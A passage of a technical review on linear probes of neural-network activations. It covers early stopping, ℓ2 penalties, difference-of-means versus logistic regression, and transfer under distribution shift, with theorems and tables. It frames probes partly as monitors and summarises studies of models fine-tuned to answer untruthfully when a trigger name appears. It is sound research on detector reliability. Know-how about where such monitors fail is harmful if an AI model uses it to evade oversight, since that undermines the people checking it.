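which is squared loss with the labels doubled and the step size divided by four. The two differ by less than 0.005 while scores stay between −1 and 1, but by 0.27 at a score of 3 on the correct side. By then, the curvature of the logistic loss has also fallen from 0.25 to about 0.05. The directions no longer evolve separately, and the weights grow without limit instead of settling at c/λ. Wu and colleagues caution that the path of gradient descent on logistic loss need not even pass close to the best weights for the population. They had to develop a different kind of argument for it.

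### A bound on loss and length together

Wu and colleagues assume that activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. They also assume that the logistic model is correct, so an example x has label +1 with probability σ(w*·x), where w* is the true weight vector. An example with w*·x = 1 has a 73% chance of being labelled +1 and is otherwise labelled −1, so even the best classifier makes errors. But the activations vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so gradient descent can still fit every training label, including those that disagree with the sign of w*·x.

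Their argument rests on an inequality that compares the weights after t steps with any fixed vector u. Write L for the average training loss. If the step size is small enough, then

L(w_t) + ‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, give a short proof for any smooth convex loss. At each step s, the squared distance from w to u changes by a known amount:

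‖w_s − u‖² − ‖w_{s+1} − u‖² = 2η∇L(w_s)·(w_s − u) − η²‖∇L(w_s)‖².

By convexity, ∇L(w_s)·(w_s − u) is at least L(w_s) − L(u). Because the loss is smooth and the step small, each step also lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L(w_s)‖². Together these make the right-hand side at least 2η(L(w_{s+1}) − L(u)), which is at least 2η(L(w_t) − L(u)) because the loss never rises. Adding up all t steps, which start from w = 0, gives

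‖u‖² − ‖w_t − u‖² ≥ 2ηt(L(w_t) − L(u)),

which rearranges to the inequality.

Suppose u is a good classifier and training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than L(u). One step earlier, the loss was still at least L(u), so by the inequality the weights were then within ‖u‖ of u, and their length was at most 2‖u‖. Gradient descent has therefore matched the training loss of u with a weight vector at most about twice as long as u. A bound on length limits how closely a classifier can fit random labels, and so also limits the loss on new data.

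### Better probabilities and fewer examples

For u, Wu and colleagues take the true weights restricted to the k principal directions that contribute most to the true score. With the matching stopping time, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

A ln(n)/√n + R.

A is the length of the restricted vector times the square root of the activations' total variance, or 1 if that product is less than 1. R is the variance of the part of the true score that the restriction leaves out. Increasing k raises A and lowers R. If k grows slowly enough as the dataset grows, both terms go to zero, so early-stopped gradient descent approaches the best possible loss in every problem of this kind. When w* has finite length, a second theorem with a later stopping time gives a faster rate. For example, with d dimensions of equal variance, the excess loss shrinks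 roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n).

The early-stopped probe is also calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns approach the true ones as the number of training examples grows. Without early stopping, the norm of w keeps growing, so the probe assigns a probability close to 0 or 1 to nearly every example, even one whose true probability is 73%. Wu and colleagues prove that this probe's calibration error stays above a positive constant and that its expected loss on new examples goes to infinity.

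A badly calibrated classifier can still put most examples on the right side of the boundary, so Wu and colleagues also compared error rates. They considered problems in which the true score depends on only a few directions while the activations vary in about n ln n dimensions. In these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant times

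1/√(ln n).

Halving this bound requires multiplying ln n by four, for example by going from a thousand examples to a trillion. For early-stopped gradient descent, the guarantee on the loss implies that the excess error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, if A stays bounded and R is negligible. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many examples. The number of examples needed to reach a small excess error is therefore polynomial in the inverse of that error with early stopping, but exponential when fitting every label.

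The comparison is between problems in which the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples, n. A language model's activations have a fixed number of dimensions, so noisy data stop being separable once there are enough examples. For activations with 4,096 entries, n ln n reaches the number of dimensions at about 635 examples, a plausible size for a probing dataset. The constants in the theorem are unknown, so we can't use it to calculate how much accuracy such a probe would lose.

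Wu and colleagues also simulated a problem with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, in which the variance of the i-th direction was 1/i² and the true weights used only the first 100 directions. The expected loss and the error rate were both close to the best possible at a suitable stopping time, and both rose once gradient descent began to fit all the labels. In the image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained, by contrast, validation error kept falling while validation loss rose. With noisy labels, accuracy can fall when the loss rises late in training.

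The theorem gives no usable rule for when to stop. Its stopping time is when the training loss falls to that of the restricted true weights. Those weights are unknown in practice, so the guarantee is for the best choice of stopping time. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) describes the usual substitute of tracking the loss on separate data and keeping the weights from the step where it was lowest. The paper also proposes a way to calculate the stopping time without separate data, but for squared loss. For a probe used to rank examples, held-out AUROC is safer to track than held-out loss.

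### Early stopping compared with an ℓ2 penalty

A penalty on the length of w also keeps the weights short, and the same inequality shows how close the two methods are. Let u be the weight vector that minimises

L(u) + (κ/2)‖u‖²,

and match the strength of the penalty to the length of training by setting κ = 1/(ηt). The inequality then reads

L(w_t) + (κ/2)‖w_t − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (κ/2)‖u‖².

Since u minimises the penalised loss, moving from u to w_t must raise that loss by at least (κ/2)‖w_t − u‖²:

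L(u) + (κ/2)‖u‖² + (κ/2)‖w_t − u‖² ≤ L(w_t) + (κ/2)‖w_t‖².

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves

‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2.

So the distance between u and w_t is at most 71% of the length of w_t. This means the angle between them is at most 45 degrees, and w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u. Wu and colleagues prove this for every convex and smooth loss and every stopping time.

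An angle of 45 degrees is large for a probe, but early stopping and a penalty often give much closer directions. In the earlier example with three points in the plane, scikit-learn's default penalty, C = 1, gave a direction of 31 degrees. Its penalty strength is κ = 1/(Cn), which is 1/3 for three examples. With a step size of 0.03, the matching time is step 100, when gradient descent was at 26 degrees. The lengths of the two weight vectors differed by a factor of 1.3. For C = 1,000, the matching time is step 100,000, and the two directions are within a degree of each other.

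The same conversion applies to real probes. Setting C = 1 with 1,000 training examples corresponds roughly to ηt = 1,000, or 10,000 steps of size 0.1, if steps of that size are stable. Researchers comparing a scikit-learn probe with one trained by gradient descent can check whether Cn and ηt are similar before attributing a difference between the probes to anything else.

For squared loss, Ali and colleagues compared early stopping with an L2 penalty along each direction of the data. In the limit of infinitely small steps, after t steps at learning rate η, gradient descent reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−ηtλ) of the final weight along a direction of variance λ. The matching penalty, with strength κ, gives a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of that weight.

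| Variance of the direction | Early stopping | ℓ2 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1κ | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| κ | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10κ | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Early stopping and a ridge penalty both shrink a probe's weights along low-variance directions, but early stopping separates the directions it fits from those it doesn't more sharply. Ali and colleagues prove that, at every point of training and for any input data, the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under a ridge penalty of matching strength. When the stopping time and the penalty are each set to their best values, and the error is averaged over true weight vectors that point in all directions equally often, early stopping's error is never smaller than the penalty's, but it is at most only 1.22 times as large.

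Paik and colleagues derived a looser relation for all smooth convex losses. After t steps, the training loss plus ‖w‖²/(4ηt) is at most the minimum, over all weights w, of the training loss plus a penalty four times as strong, ‖w‖²/(ηt). In their experiments with linear, logistic and Poisson regression, early stopping and the ℓ2 penalty gave similar weights and similar prediction error, whether there were more dimensions than examples or fewer.

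Early stopping and a regularisation penalty have similar effects, so combining them may add little. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) simulated problems with 40 examples and 100 dimensions. When the penalty was weaker than the best one, early stopping reduced the error to about the level that the best penalty achieved without it. When the penalty was at its best value or stronger, early stopping didn't help. By analogy, a probe trained to convergence with a well-chosen penalty already has most of the benefit of early stopping, although nobody has proved this for logistic loss.

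### Where the two paths meet

On separable data, the early-stopped and penalised weights both turn towards the maximum-margin direction, so the angle between them eventually goes to zero. The distance between them could still grow, because both lengths go to infinity.

Wu and colleagues show that this distance also goes to zero, for a suitable matching of penalties to stopping times, if the support vectors with a positive coefficient in the maximum-margin solution span the same space as the whole training set. This condition holds when every example is such a support vector, which is common in high dimensions.

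Their counterexample has just two points, both with the label +1:

x₁ = (γ, 0) and x₂ = (γ, γ₂), with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1.

The maximum-margin vector is (1/γ, 0). It gives both points a score of exactly 1, but it is a multiple of x₁, so x₂ has a coefficient of zero. Under both methods, the second weight therefore becomes negligible relative to the first. But x₂ is as close to the boundary as x₁, so it keeps increasing the second weight. Under gradient descent, that weight grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the first weight. With a penalty it grows slightly more slowly, because the penalty continually shrinks the contribution of earlier updates. The distance between the gradient descent and penalised vectors is at least of order ln ln ‖w‖, however penalties are matched to stopping times.

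This matters more for the theory than for probes. Even when the weight vector has a length of one million, ln ln ‖w‖ is only 2.6. The angle between the two vectors still goes to zero, so both methods would eventually rank almost all examples in the same order.

### The best possible rate in a Gaussian mixture

Wu and colleagues show that early stopping can beat any classifier that fits all the labels, but leave open whether another method would do better still. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) answers this question for a different model of the data. The two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ, and noise flips each label with probability p. When p is above zero, the logistic model is wrong for such data, because it implies that examples far from the boundary almost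 always have the expected label, whereas here a fraction p of them don't.

The best classifier has the direction w* = Σ⁻¹μ. Buna and colleagues stop training at the first step where the length of w reaches four times that of w*. They prove that the excess error then shrinks at the fastest rate any method, linear or not, can guarantee, provided the variances of the principal directions fall quickly and smoothly. If the i-th variance is proportional to 1/i², the excess error shrinks as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many examples. If the variances fall exponentially, it shrinks as ln(n)/n.

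With n training examples and about n ln n dimensions, any linear classifier that fits every training label has an excess error of at least order 1/ln n. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of examples. Unlike Wu and colleagues' bound, it holds even when the true score depends on many directions.

When d is far larger than n, the bound is of order n/d, which makes it very weak. Cao and colleagues proved that in this regime a maximum-margin classifier can fit noisy labels and still make few errors. Whether a probe benefits from early stopping therefore depends partly on how many directions its activations vary substantially in. The Llama activations that Ying and colleagues studied vary mostly along a small share of their dimensions. This is closer to the quickly falling variances that Buna and colleagues assume than to equal variance in every direction, but Buna and colleagues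 didn't test their theorem on language models.

Buna and colleagues simulated data of a realistic size for a probe, with 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped. The excess error fell and then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit, whether the variances fell as 1/i² or exponentially. As in Wu and colleagues' theorem, the stopping time depends on quantities that are unknown in practice, here μ and Σ. Buna and colleagues present their result as a proof that a good stopping time exists, not as a procedure for finding one.

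Wu and colleagues and Buna and colleagues both assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training data. A spurious feature that predicts the label in that distribution counts as useful signal, so their theorems don't imply that early stopping makes a probe rely on it less.

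## Does a difference-of-means probe transfer better than logistic regression?

Difference-of-means probes have transferred better than logistic regression in several comparisons, but the advantage varies between datasets and sometimes disappears. The probe uses the direction μ₊ − μ₋, which is also the direction of logistic regression's first gradient descent step on balanced data. It needs no optimiser, step size or penalty.

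### Why logistic regression tilts away from truth

Marks and Tegmark, who call the method mass-mean probing, argue for it with a hypothetical dataset in which truth lies along a direction t. Another feature, which varies independently of truth, lies along a direction f. If f is not at right angles to t, this feature also moves activations along t, which makes true and false statements harder to tell apart in that direction.

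Logistic regression on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which tilts away from the direction t to cancel the nuisance feature. The difference of means does not tilt, because the nuisance feature has the same average in both classes and drops out of the subtraction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that overlapping directions may be typical, citing the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

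A two-dimensional example makes the trade-off concrete. Let t = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8), and let each activation be

x = yt + sf + noise,

where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The nuisance s follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points exactly along t. Its score is y + 0.6s plus noise. The nuisance term has a standard deviation of 1.2, so it often outweighs the label.

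The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to f, so its score is 0.8y plus noise. This removes the nuisance completely but loses a fifth of the truth signal. The tilt is clearly worthwhile on data like these.

### The covariance correction

Marks and Tegmark also give a version of their probe that tilts by the right amount for the training distribution:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. This is the formula for linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher introduced in 1936. It is equivalent to whitening the activations within each class and then taking the difference of means. In the example, the corrected direction is (0.83, −0.56), which is 34 degrees from t.

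Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression on unlimited data finds exactly this direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. In that setting, the two probes differ only in whether Σ⁻¹ is applied. Marks and Tegmark applied it only when they tested a probe on held-out statements from its own training dataset, and used the plain difference of means for every other dataset.

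An ℓ2 penalty gives intermediate amounts of tilt. With squared loss and a penalty of strength κ, the best weights point along

(Σ + κI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix. With κ = 0 the correction is complete, and as κ grows the direction approaches the difference of means. Logistic regression on balanced, centred data behaves similarly. A comparison of "logistic regression" with the difference of means therefore depends on how strongly the researcher penalised the logistic regression.

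The correction is also hard to estimate. For 4,096-dimensional activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and even with somewhat more examples, its inverse magnifies errors in the low-variance directions. A difference-of-means probe can therefore transfer better because it has less to estimate, even if the nuisance is the same in the source and target data.

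### Changing the nuisance

Suppose we train probes on the two-dimensional data and then replace the nuisance with a different one of the same strength. The table shows the AUROC, calculated with the formula for normally distributed scores, for three directions: the difference of means, the fully corrected direction, and a partly corrected direction with κ = 4, which tilts by 16 degrees.

| Nuisance in the target data | Difference of means | Partly corrected | Fully corrected |
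| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in the source data | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Along (0, 1) | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Along (0.6, −0.8) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The tilt barely hurts transfer if the nuisance disappears, but hurts it substantially if a new nuisance appears in a direction to which the tilted probe gives weight. The difference of means gives no weight to (0, 1), so variation along that axis can't affect it, but the corrected probe acquired a large weight there to cancel the old nuisance.

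Over the first three rows, the partly corrected probe has the best worst case, at 0.94. Neither an uncorrected nor a fully corrected probe is a safe default for a monitor whose target data might contain the old nuisance or a new one. In the last row, the new nuisance overlaps with truth as much as the old one did but from the other side, and any amount of tilting makes the results worse.

### Filters and patterns

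The two directions also answer different questions. Haufe and colleagues drew the distinction in neuroimaging in 2014, and Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply it to neural networks. A **filter** is the direction that best predicts a concept from the activations. A **pattern** is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. If the concept varies independently of everything else in the data, the difference of means is the pattern, and

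filter = Σ⁻¹ × pattern,

up to a constant factor. The two coincide when activations vary equally in every direction, and otherwise they usually differ.

In the two-dimensional example, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (0.83, −0.56). We could try to remove truth from the activations by deleting either direction. If we delete the pattern, the remaining direction separates true from false statements no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. If we delete the filter, the AUROC is still 0.65. So the pattern is better for editing activations, but the filter is the better detector as long as the nuisance stays the same.

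Fel and colleagues compared directions between and beyond these two with continuum regression, a method that Stone and Brooks published in 1990. It looks for the unit vector v that maximises

R²(v) · V(v)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the score v·x and the label, V is the variance of the score, and γ sets how much variance counts. With γ = 0, only prediction matters and the result is the filter. With γ = 1, the product is the squared covariance between score and label, and the result is the difference of means. As γ grows further, the direction approaches the first principal component, whatever the labels are. In the two-dimensional example, it would swing from 34 degrees on one side of t to 46 degrees on the other, where it lies close to the nuisance.

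Their experiment used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so a classifier can predict the labels from either the bird or the background. For each value of γ, they estimated a direction for the background from the activations of DINOv2, an image model. They then trained a bird classifier on the same activations, with a penalty for relying on that direction. If the direction is right, the classifier should learn to ignore the background.

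At the filter end, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Penalising the direction of an ordinary logistic probe did better. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell as the direction turned towards the principal component. The nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 points more accurate near γ = 1.5 than at the difference of means, while the linear one did not improve.

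This supports using the pattern to specify what a network should ignore. It doesn't show that the pattern is a better probe, because nobody tested these directions as detectors on new data. Estimation noise may also have hurt the filter, since the validation set had only 512 images for activations with 384 entries.

### The first comparisons on language models

The earliest direct comparisons date from 2023 and use models that are now several generations old. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple datasets, such as statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, and averaged their accuracy over the datasets not used for training. Logistic regression did better than the difference of means on LLaMA-2-7B, and the two were about equal on the 13B and 70B models. The difference of means also did poorly on the 70B model, for unexplained reasons, when the training data combined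 city statements with their negations. Bao and colleagues likewise found little difference between these probes in the more capable Llama models.

Marks and Tegmark's evidence for the difference of means is therefore its causal effect, not its accuracy. They gave the model a statement about the meaning of a Spanish word and asked whether it was true. For false statements, they added a vector along the probe's direction to the activations and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". An effect of 1 means the model became as confident in "TRUE" as it was for true statements, and 0 means nothing changed. They also ran the reverse experiment on true statements.

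Across five training sets, two models and both experiments, the difference of means had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gap was widest on LLaMA-2-13B. With probes trained on city statements, the effect on false statements was 0.77 for the difference of means and 0.13 for logistic regression. Logistic regression had the larger effect only when the aim was to make LLaMA-2-70B reject true statements, where it scored 0.99 and the difference of means scored 0.89 with the same training data.

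Part of this advantage could come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They made each one just long enough that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give the same probe score as the average true statement's. The difference-of-means vector is therefore as long as the distance between the class means. A vector from a probe at an angle θ to the mean difference is cos θ times as long, so a logistic regression vector 60 degrees away would be only half as long.

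A large causal effect also doesn't show that a probe transfers well. Marks and Tegmark trained one pair of probes without truth labels, on ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes classified true and false statements poorly, and did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet the difference-of-means probe had a causal effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, more than any logistic probe in the same experiment. In the Spanish data, the truth of a statement has a correlation of 0.95 with its likelihood, which may explain the result.

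The strongest early evidence on transfer comes from Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned 24 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to judge addition problems correctly if the prompt named "Alice" and to judge them as if the first digit of every sum were one higher if it named "Bob". They then trained probes on Alice's easy problems, where the shorter of the two numbers being added had at most two digits, and tested whether the probes could still identify correct sums in Bob's hard problems, where the shorter number had at least four.

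The difference-of-means probe had an average AUROC of 0.81 on Bob's hard problems, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for linear discriminant analysis. It also had the highest AUROC with each of the three prompt formats that Mallen and Belrose tried. The comparison with discriminant analysis is the most informative, because both methods use the same class means and differ only in that discriminant analysis multiplies their difference by Σ⁻¹. This correction lowered AUROC by 0.08, as Marks and Tegmark's argument would predict if the nuisance features changed between Alice and Bob. But each probe had 4,096 training examples, about the same as the number of dimensions in the larger models' activations, so errors in estimating the covariance could also have caused the drop.

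### Medical questions in four writing styles

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) changes the writing style while keeping the facts the same. A language model rewrote 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet text. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on the textbook versions to detect correct answers in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

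When the style changed, AUROC on held-out facts fell by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the difference of means. Both scored about 0.68 on the new styles, because logistic regression started higher on textbook prose, at 0.775 compared with about 0.754. The difference between the two drops is also small compared with the effect of how the layer was chosen, which changed the logistic probe's drop from as little as 0.080 to as much as 0.160.

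The results differ greatly between styles and between token positions, which the averages don't show. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models, using activations from either the last token of the question or the first token of the answer.

| Style | Logistic, question token | Difference of means, question token | Logistic, answer token | Difference of means, answer token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
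| Textbook (training style) | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| Casual | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |

At the question token, in all four models, the difference of means did better on clinical notes and logistic regression did better on patient questions. Logistic regression also did better in three of the four models on both textbook prose and casual text. The question-token figures for the three new styles include rewritten versions of the training facts, which could favour the probe that fitted those facts more closely. At the answer token, the difference of means did better in every new style but much worse on textbook prose.

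Clinical notes, which use abbreviations and sentence fragments, were the hardest style for the logistic probe in every model. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the ℓ2 penalty tied this probe too closely to textbook style. This seems backwards, since a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. The penalty was more likely too weak. With 800 training statements and activations of 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, a weakly penalised logistic regression could probably fit every label. Repeating the comparison with several penalty strengths would show whether the advantage on clinical notes comes from the difference of means or from strong regularisation in general.

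The comparison also covers only changes of style. The logistic probe lost about twice as much, 0.21, on questions from a different medical exam.

### A partial least squares probe

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary linear probe with partial least squares (PLS) restricted to one component, which is equivalent to a difference-of-means probe. The aim is to stop a model's reasoning early when a maths problem has no answer, for example because some information is missing.

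PLS chooses the unit vector w whose score has the largest squared covariance with the label. That covariance is w·c, where c is the vector of covariances between each activation entry and y. If half of the labels are +1 and half are −1, the average label is zero, so

c = E[xy] = ½μ₊ − ½μ₋ = ½(μ₊ − μ₋).

The dot product w·c is largest when w points along c, which is the difference-of-means direction. If a fraction π of the examples is positive, the same calculation gives c = 2π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋), so unbalanced classes change only the length of c. Some PLS software first rescales each entry of the activations to unit variance. The result is then the difference of means of the rescaled activations.

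Xie and colleagues set each probe's threshold on answerable problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and applied it to four other benchmarks. One of these, GSM-MC, also draws on GSM8K, while the other three contain new kinds of problems. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answerable problems that the probe wrongly flagged as unanswerable, followed by the percentage of unanswerable problems that it correctly flagged.

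| Benchmark | DeepSeek-14B, linear probe | DeepSeek-14B, PLS | Qwen3-14B, linear probe | Qwen3-14B, PLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-MC | 3.0 / 64.0 | 5.0 / 68.0 | 6.0 / 88.0 | 11.0 / 99.0 |
| UMWP | 4.4 / 56.1 | 6.1 / 51.8 | 2.6 / 68.0 | 13.6 / 89.9 |
| MiP | 30.8 / 88.5 | 7.7 / 84.6 | 40.4 / 94.2 | 19.2 / 98.1 |
| MMLU maths | 30.8 / 97.7 | 2.3 / 87.2 | 40.6 / 95.5 | 12.8 / 95.5 |

On MiP and MMLU, PLS raised far fewer false alarms than the linear probe in both models. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU, it did so without missing more unanswerable problems, so the improvement wasn't just the result of a stricter threshold. On GSM-MC and UMWP, however, PLS raised more false alarms in both models. For DeepSeek-14B on UMWP, it also caught fewer unanswerable problems.

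Xie and colleagues think the linear probe relied on a fragile combination of several signals, and they used PLS to test that idea, not to propose a better detector. The results fit the idea, but they were measured at fixed thresholds, so they depend on how far all the scores move as well as on how well the scores separate the classes. A probe with large weights along low-variance directions is especially vulnerable, because even a small offset in those directions can push every score past the threshold. Reporting AUROC for both probes would separate the two effects. MiP is also small, with only 52 problems, so the fall from 30.8% to 7.7% for DeepSeek-14B means 4 false alarms instead of 16.

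### When a spurious feature predicts the label

The argument for the difference of means assumes that the nuisance varies independently of the label. If the two are correlated in the source data, subtracting the class means no longer cancels the nuisance, and the difference of means can be much worse than logistic regression.

In the earlier calculation with 100 examples, ten of which contradict the spurious feature, averaging does much worse than the maximum-margin classifier. Multiplying each activation by its label and averaging the results gives a weight of 1 to the transferable feature and (90 × 10 − 10 × 10)/100 = 8 to the spurious one. The maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature only about 0.6 times the weight of the transferable one.

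When a new example's spurious feature has the wrong sign, the transferable feature adds 1 to the difference-of-means score and the spurious feature subtracts 80. The probe therefore misclassifies such examples, including the ten in the training set, which the maximum-margin classifier gets right.

Collecting ten times as much data fixed the maximum-margin classifier, but it doesn't change the difference of means, because the class means depend on the proportion of exceptions, not their number. The covariance correction would help if the covariance could be estimated well. The spurious feature varies within each class and the transferable one doesn't, so the correction would move weight back to the transferable feature.

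Negation is an example of this in a real model. One direction in the activations has the opposite relation to truth when a statement contains "not". A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements includes all of that direction, so it should rank false negated statements above true ones in the early layers, where the direction dominates.

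## When does early stopping help or harm under distribution shift?

Early stopping helps a probe transfer when the features it learns first still predict the label in the target data, and harms transfer when they don't. A two-feature example shows both outcomes from the same training run.

### One training run, two target datasets

Take the earlier four-point dataset, in which a feature of size 10 agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and a feature of size 1 always agrees. Call them the strong and the weak feature, since here either one may be transferable. Writing the strong feature first, z is (10, 1) for 90% of examples and (−10, 1) for the other 10%, which are the exceptions. The first gradient step from w = 0 points along the average,

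0.9 × (10, 1) + 0.1 × (−10, 1) = (8, 1).

A probe with these weights gives the exceptions a score of −80 + 1 = −79, so its training accuracy is 90%. The maximum-margin direction is again (0, 1), which uses only the weak feature.

In one possible target dataset, the strong feature is transferable and still agrees with the label 90% of the time, but the weak feature always disagrees with the label. The early probe is 90% accurate and the maximum-margin probe 0%. In another, the strong feature is spurious and always disagrees with the label, while the weak feature still always agrees. The early probe is then 0% accurate and the maximum-margin probe 100%.

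The table shows the probe as it moves between these two extremes, with a step size of 0.01. The second and third columns give the size of each feature's contribution to the score, which is the feature's weight times the feature's size.

| Steps | Strong feature | Weak feature | Training accuracy | Target accuracy, weak feature reverses | Target accuracy, strong feature reverses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
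| 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 100 | 2.05 | 0.19 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1.12 | 3.98 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 million | 1.10 | 8.70 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The switch comes at about step 1,000, when the weak feature's contribution overtakes the strong one's. The probe then starts to label the training exceptions correctly. Its accuracy goes from high to low on one target dataset and from low to high on the other, so no stopping time gives high accuracy on both.

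Varying the strength of an ℓ2 penalty produces the same switch. With 100 training examples, scikit-learn's logistic regression behaves like the early probe when C is below about 0.14 and like the late probe when C is above that, including at the default of C = 1.

Stopping time matters this much only if the strong feature is large and the training data contain exceptions. If the feature's size were 1, the first step would point along (0.8, 1), and the probe would label the exceptions correctly from the start. If the strong feature agreed with the label in every training example, every z would be (10, 1) and the direction of w would never change. This may partly explain the failures on negated statements. When a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, the polarity-dependent direction never disagrees with truth in the training data, so training for longer does little to reduce the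 probe's reliance on that direction.

### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues analysed the second case, in which the strong feature is spurious. They call the problem a statistical skew: because the majority outnumbers the minority, gradient descent stopped at any finite time still relies on the spurious feature, even where the maximum-margin classifier ignores it. (A geometric skew, by contrast, makes the maximum-margin classifier itself use the feature.)

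Their proof uses the exponential loss, exp(−w·z), and infinitely small steps. It assumes that the transferable features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, which rules out a geometric skew. Let the spurious feature have size B and weight v, and let it agree with the label in a fraction p of the training examples. At each moment, v changes in proportion to

p exp(−Bv) − (1 − p) exp(Bv).

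The first term is the pull of the majority and the second that of the minority. They balance when

Bv = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)),

so a probe that starts from zero never exceeds this contribution. For p = 0.9 the limit is 1.10. The logistic loss overshoots it early in training, as in the table, and then settles back to the same value.

The spurious contribution therefore stays roughly constant, and its relative influence shrinks only because the transferable contribution keeps growing as ln t, where t is the number of steps times the step size. The ratio of the spurious contribution to the transferable one falls as 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that is zero when p = 0.5 and grows with the correlation. When both features have size 1 and p = 0.9, their exact solution gives a ratio of 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and 0.06 at t = 100 million.

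A probe can rely somewhat on a spurious feature without making errors. After 10,000 steps in the table, the probe correctly labels every example whose strong feature is reversed, because 3.98 exceeds 1.12. It would fail if the strong feature were also four times larger in the target data. After a million steps, the feature would have to be about eight times larger to cause failure. For this reason, Nagarajan and colleagues varied both the size of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label in their tests.

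To isolate the effect in neural networks, they built a control dataset from two copies of the same images. The spurious feature agreed with the label in the first copy and disagreed in the second. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged but change the average gradient. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the ten-to-one version were more vulnerable to shifts in the spurious feature than networks trained on the control dataset. These networks learned their own features, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in a linear probe.

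Longer training also helps less when activations contain noise that a probe can memorise. In the earlier calculation with 100 examples, even the maximum-margin classifier mislabels new exceptions.

### What control tasks measure

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports the best-known experiment that varies a probe's training time. It tests whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's own capacity to memorise. In the main task, a probe uses the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one of the same 45 tags at random and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag.

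Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points.

Hewitt and Liang then cut the maximum number of training steps from 100,000 to as few as 1,500. This had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech, but it made nonlinear probes more selective on a second task, predicting each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. Of the six ways they tried to limit a probe's complexity, all but early stopping and dropout (randomly zeroing inputs during training) had settings that gave both high accuracy and high selectivity. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, worked at well-chosen strengths. On the grammatical-tree task, it raised the selectivity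 of a one-hidden-layer probe from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

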